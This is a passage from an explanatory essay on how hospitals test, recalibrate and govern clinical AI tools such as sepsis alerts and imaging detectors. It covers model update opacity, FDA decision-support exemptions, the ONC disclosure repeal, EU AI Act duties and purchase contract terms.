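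Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem update opacity, meaning that even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Clinicians learn from experience when to rely on a tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint accuracy of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as people relearned how the model behaved. Ordinary explanations don't show why the output changed because they describe only the current version.

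A hospital can measure the disruption without understanding it by using the compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If a top score counts as right, the compatibility of Transpara's update is 98% for cancers found at screening (631 of 642) and 73% for those found later (66 of 90). For a risk score with no fixed threshold, the equivalent is the share of patient pairs the old version ranked correctly that the new version also ranks correctly. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) found that models with equivalent discrimination could differ significantly on this measure, and that developers could train for it directly. A hospital could reasonably ask for the more compatible of two equally accurate updates.

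An update can also change what a given score means. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested two versions of a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median score jumped from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, the new version found 17 more cases of tuberculosis but gave 553 more false alarms, which lowered specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. With a new threshold, it found 253 of the 280 cases, as many as the old version had, though not necessarily in the same people. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of such detectors, recommends treating an update as a change to a clinical intervention. The hospital would keep using the current version until it had silently tested and recalibrated the new one, and would be ready to switch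 back.

A fixed set of cases can miss problems that appear only in newer data. It wouldn't have revealed the effect of the software upgrade on the British mammography machines, because the old images came from the old software. The hospital therefore also needs a short silent trial on live data. If the maker sees the cases, or the hospital keeps choosing fixes by their results on them, the results will gradually overstate how well the model performs. And if the set was chosen to include many difficult cases, the hospital can use it to compare two versions but not to set a threshold for ordinary patients. Codlin and colleagues give this warning about their own collection, which left out most people with normal X-rays.

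The hospital also has to retest its own fixes. If the maker retrains the sepsis model to allow for beta-blockers, the confusion rule may add only false alerts. Doctors who have learned to distrust low scores in patients on beta-blockers may keep doing so.

Somebody therefore has to tell clinicians what has changed. Hatherley considers "update cards", short notes on each new version's accuracy and limits, but doubts that general figures would help a doctor with a particular patient. Frequent notes would also add to the doctor's workload. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the tool. Nurses at the hypothetical hospital might hear that low scores are now more trustworthy in patients on beta-blockers, while the statistician gets the full comparison.

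### Errors with no recognisable pattern

If the hip-fracture network had not been used on abnormal bones, it would still have made seven of its ten errors. One of the seven was a missed fracture so badly displaced that a doctor would consider it easy to spot. Heatmaps suggested that the network focused most on the inner edge of the bone, where the broken pieces may have lined up by chance in a smooth curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that little can be determined from a single error.

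A lower threshold might still have caught the missed fracture. The network's AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so this one must have scored higher than nearly all the unbroken hips. Lowering the threshold would protect against similar misses even if no one knew their cause, but it would also produce some false alarms.

Similarly, the confusion rule would leave 125 septic patients on beta-blockers undetected, along with the 525 others. Some of these misses may belong to groups that nobody has noticed yet. Others may have nothing in common that the records contain, and for these, as Lang objected, the hospital can't prevent the next miss by looking for the cause of the last one. It can only rely on protections that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as a second reader for every film or a repeat examination of any patient who looks sicker than her score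 indicates. It should also keep the details of each case, because a miss that happens once in one hospital may have happened thirty times across all the hospitals that use the tool, which may be enough to show a pattern.

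## Who may test and change the model

At the hypothetical hospital, staff could lower the alert threshold for patients on beta-blockers or write the confusion rule, but only the maker could retrain the model. What each party may do depends on medical device law, the purchase contract and technical access.

| Task | Hospital | Maker | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | Sets it, if the product allows | Provides the setting | Rarely involved |
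| Recalibrate the scores | Can do so outside the product, using logged scores | Can build the correction in | May treat the hospital's software as a medical device |
| Retrain the model or add inputs | Can supply cases and ask | Does the work | Reviews significant changes to devices |
| Stop a dangerous version | Switches it off locally | Repairs or withdraws it everywhere | Can order a recall if it is a device |

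### Which tools the FDA regulates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions, and the FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
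2. work with medical information about patients, or with sources such as clinical guidelines;
3. offer recommendations to clinicians, without giving a specific diagnosis or directing treatment;
4. let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first condition. Sepsis alerts fail the third and fourth, and the FDA's guidance lists them by name as devices. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

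Other risk scores are harder to classify. A single score counts as a specific output, so it fails the third condition. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it wouldn't enforce those rules for a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the tool if the prediction covered the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to examine the basis of the prediction.

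The regulatory status of some scores used on wards remains unsettled. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official said that some 24-hour predictions may still qualify for the exemption and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A language-model assistant can also qualify for the exemption if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

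### What clinicians must be able to review

Under the fourth condition, makers should identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language its general method, the data behind it and its validation results, according to the guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The results should include any groups in which performance varied or wasn't tested. Makers don't have to publish the model's weights. The software should also alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The FDA expects all this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

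In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and reports summary results. The tool still counts as a device because doctors can't tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the training patients resemble their own, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The maker of a secret model can therefore disclose this information or accept regulation as a device.

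The disclosure condition for exemption from FDA review is probably a weak safeguard against individual errors. In Jabbour's trial, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The disclosures are more useful to the hospital's statisticians, who can use them to decide which groups to audit first. But a tool that discloses enough to qualify for the exemption also avoids FDA review, so the hospital may be the first outsider to test it.

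### When a hospital's own fix may count as a device

The four conditions depend on what software does, regardless of who wrote it. The hospital's confusion rule would search patients' records for signs of sepsis and alert staff, which closely matches the FDA's example of a device. A program that recalibrates the sepsis score and then triggers alerts could also count as a device. The guidance doesn't address hospitals that modify a product they have bought, so a hospital should get legal advice before building either one.

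Changing the threshold within the range the maker provides is safer, because that setting is already part of the product. Changing what staff do is safer still, because a policy such as having a nurse examine every confused patient on beta-blockers adds no software.

Adding inputs can also change a tool's regulatory status. The FDA would not regulate a tool that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment from their diagnosis, age and other illnesses, but it would regulate one that also analyses their brain scans. A hospital could create a similar problem without changing any code by using a long-term risk score to decide which patients need a doctor tonight. That new use would also need its own validation, whatever its legal status.

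### Updates approved in advance

A maker that retrains a regulated device may need a new FDA review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, American law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

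A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining if each new version catches at least 60% of cases on a fixed test set and gives no more false alerts than the old one. The maker couldn't add chest X-rays as an input unless the plan described that change. A plan can also cover separate versions for different sites, which would suit the kind of local tuning Epic's customers use.

These plans make repairs faster, but they don't entitle a hospital to a repair. A maker can have permission to retrain every year and decide not to. If it does retrain, the hospital still has to test the new version on its own cases.

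### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025, makers of this software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its measured performance and the plan for monitoring it. The companies also had to manage the tools' risks.

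ONC repealed both requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. The repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that makers may still have duties under contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law.

ONC justified the proposal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that the cost of complying discouraged investment. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. On correction, the opponents have the better argument. Even if a doctor on a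 night shift has little use for a description of the training data, a statistician planning a silent trial needs to know what the tool predicts and how well it did elsewhere.

The repeal also makes it harder for hospitals to comply with a federal nondiscrimination rule. The rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The old disclosures included whether a tool used specific demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Hospitals will now have to get that information from the maker by contract or look for it by querying the model.

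### The European Union

The European Union's medical device regulation covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and such software generally needs an outside assessment before sale. Anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that changes a threshold as the instructions allow shouldn't take on these obligations, but one that alters the product's code might. Under a separate exemption, hospitals can build devices for their own use if no product on the market would meet their patients' needs equally well, but they can't transfer these devices to another institution.

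The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but legislators have postponed them. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In its summary, the European Parliament gives two new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes emergency patient triage, so some hospital tools may face this date.
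- August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other safety laws. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* names medical devices among them.

Makers will then have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override an output and stop the system. Makers will also have to monitor the systems after sale. Hospitals will have to appoint competent people to oversee each system, monitor its performance, and suspend it and tell the maker if they suspect a serious risk. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's responsibilities for it. As with the FDA's plans, some changes don't count as substantial if the maker specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

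Hospitals will also have to keep logs under their control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for much of the correction work. In six months, the hypothetical hospital would see about 200 septic patients, barely enough for a calibration curve. Only about 30 of them would be on dialysis, so a measured sensitivity of 33% in that group would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points.

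Some of these duties may still change for medical devices. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where the law for a particular kind of product already contains similar ones.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Many American hospitals use predictive tools they haven't tested on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

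Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had developed their own models. The survey can't show how good the tests were, because a hospital that checked a sepsis alert on 40 cases could give the same answer as one that used 4,000.

Small hospitals are short of cases as well as money. One with 1,000 admissions a year would need a decade to collect 400 cases of sepsis, even with an excellent statistician. Sharing results with similar hospitals would be quicker, but the hospitals' contracts must allow it.

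### Incident reports and recalls

American hospitals must report deaths that a device may have contributed to to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Reporting depends on somebody suspecting the device. If a sepsis alert never appears, staff may see only a patient who became ill quickly. The FDA's database doesn't record how many patients each device was used on, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The reporting duty doesn't apply to decision support that isn't a device.

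Recalls give a similarly incomplete picture. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. The FDA also counts repairs, such as software updates, as recalls, so a recalled product may stay in use. The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a tool is safe, because the maker may never learn of a fault that affects only one group of patients.

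Government agencies may also find problems without announcing them. Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. Nonalgorithmic reports that the public learned of this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. A hospital could measure its own tools in the same way by logging the tool's decision and the clinician's, although the Medicare AI isn't a diagnostic tool and may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to people.

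### What to put in the contract

A hospital can secure by contract much of what the law doesn't give it.

| Term | What the hospital needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logged scores | Every score, with its inputs, time and model version, in a form the hospital can export and keep | Recalibration, subgroup audits and investigations |
| Query rights | A test copy that accepts old and altered records | Finding which input affects an error and trying out a fix |
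| Version notices | Warning before each update, time to test it, and the old version until testing ends | Comparing versions case by case |
| Disclosure | The outcome predicted, training data, validation results and monitoring plan | Designing a fair local test |
| Right to publish | Freedom to share results and faults with other hospitals and regulators | Finding failures too rare for one hospital to see |
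| A way to switch the tool off | Immediate local control, without a penalty | Stopping harm while the investigation continues |

Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the old federal disclosures in the purchase agreement and again at every model update, since an update may make the earlier disclosures inaccurate.

Makers may charge for these terms. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters expected some features to return as paid extras once certification no longer required them. ONC assumes that companies will invest their savings from the repeal rather than cut prices. Small hospitals have little bargaining power alone, so they may do better negotiating as a group.

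A hospital that can't get every contract term it wants should probably insist first on the logs and the switch. These let it measure the tool's errors, recalibrate the scores for its own analysis and stop using the tool if it does harm. Query rights come next, because without them an investigation like the one into the beta-blocker case would have to rely on past patients alone. A right to demand retraining is less useful unless the contract also sets a deadline and lets the hospital test the retrained model before it goes live.
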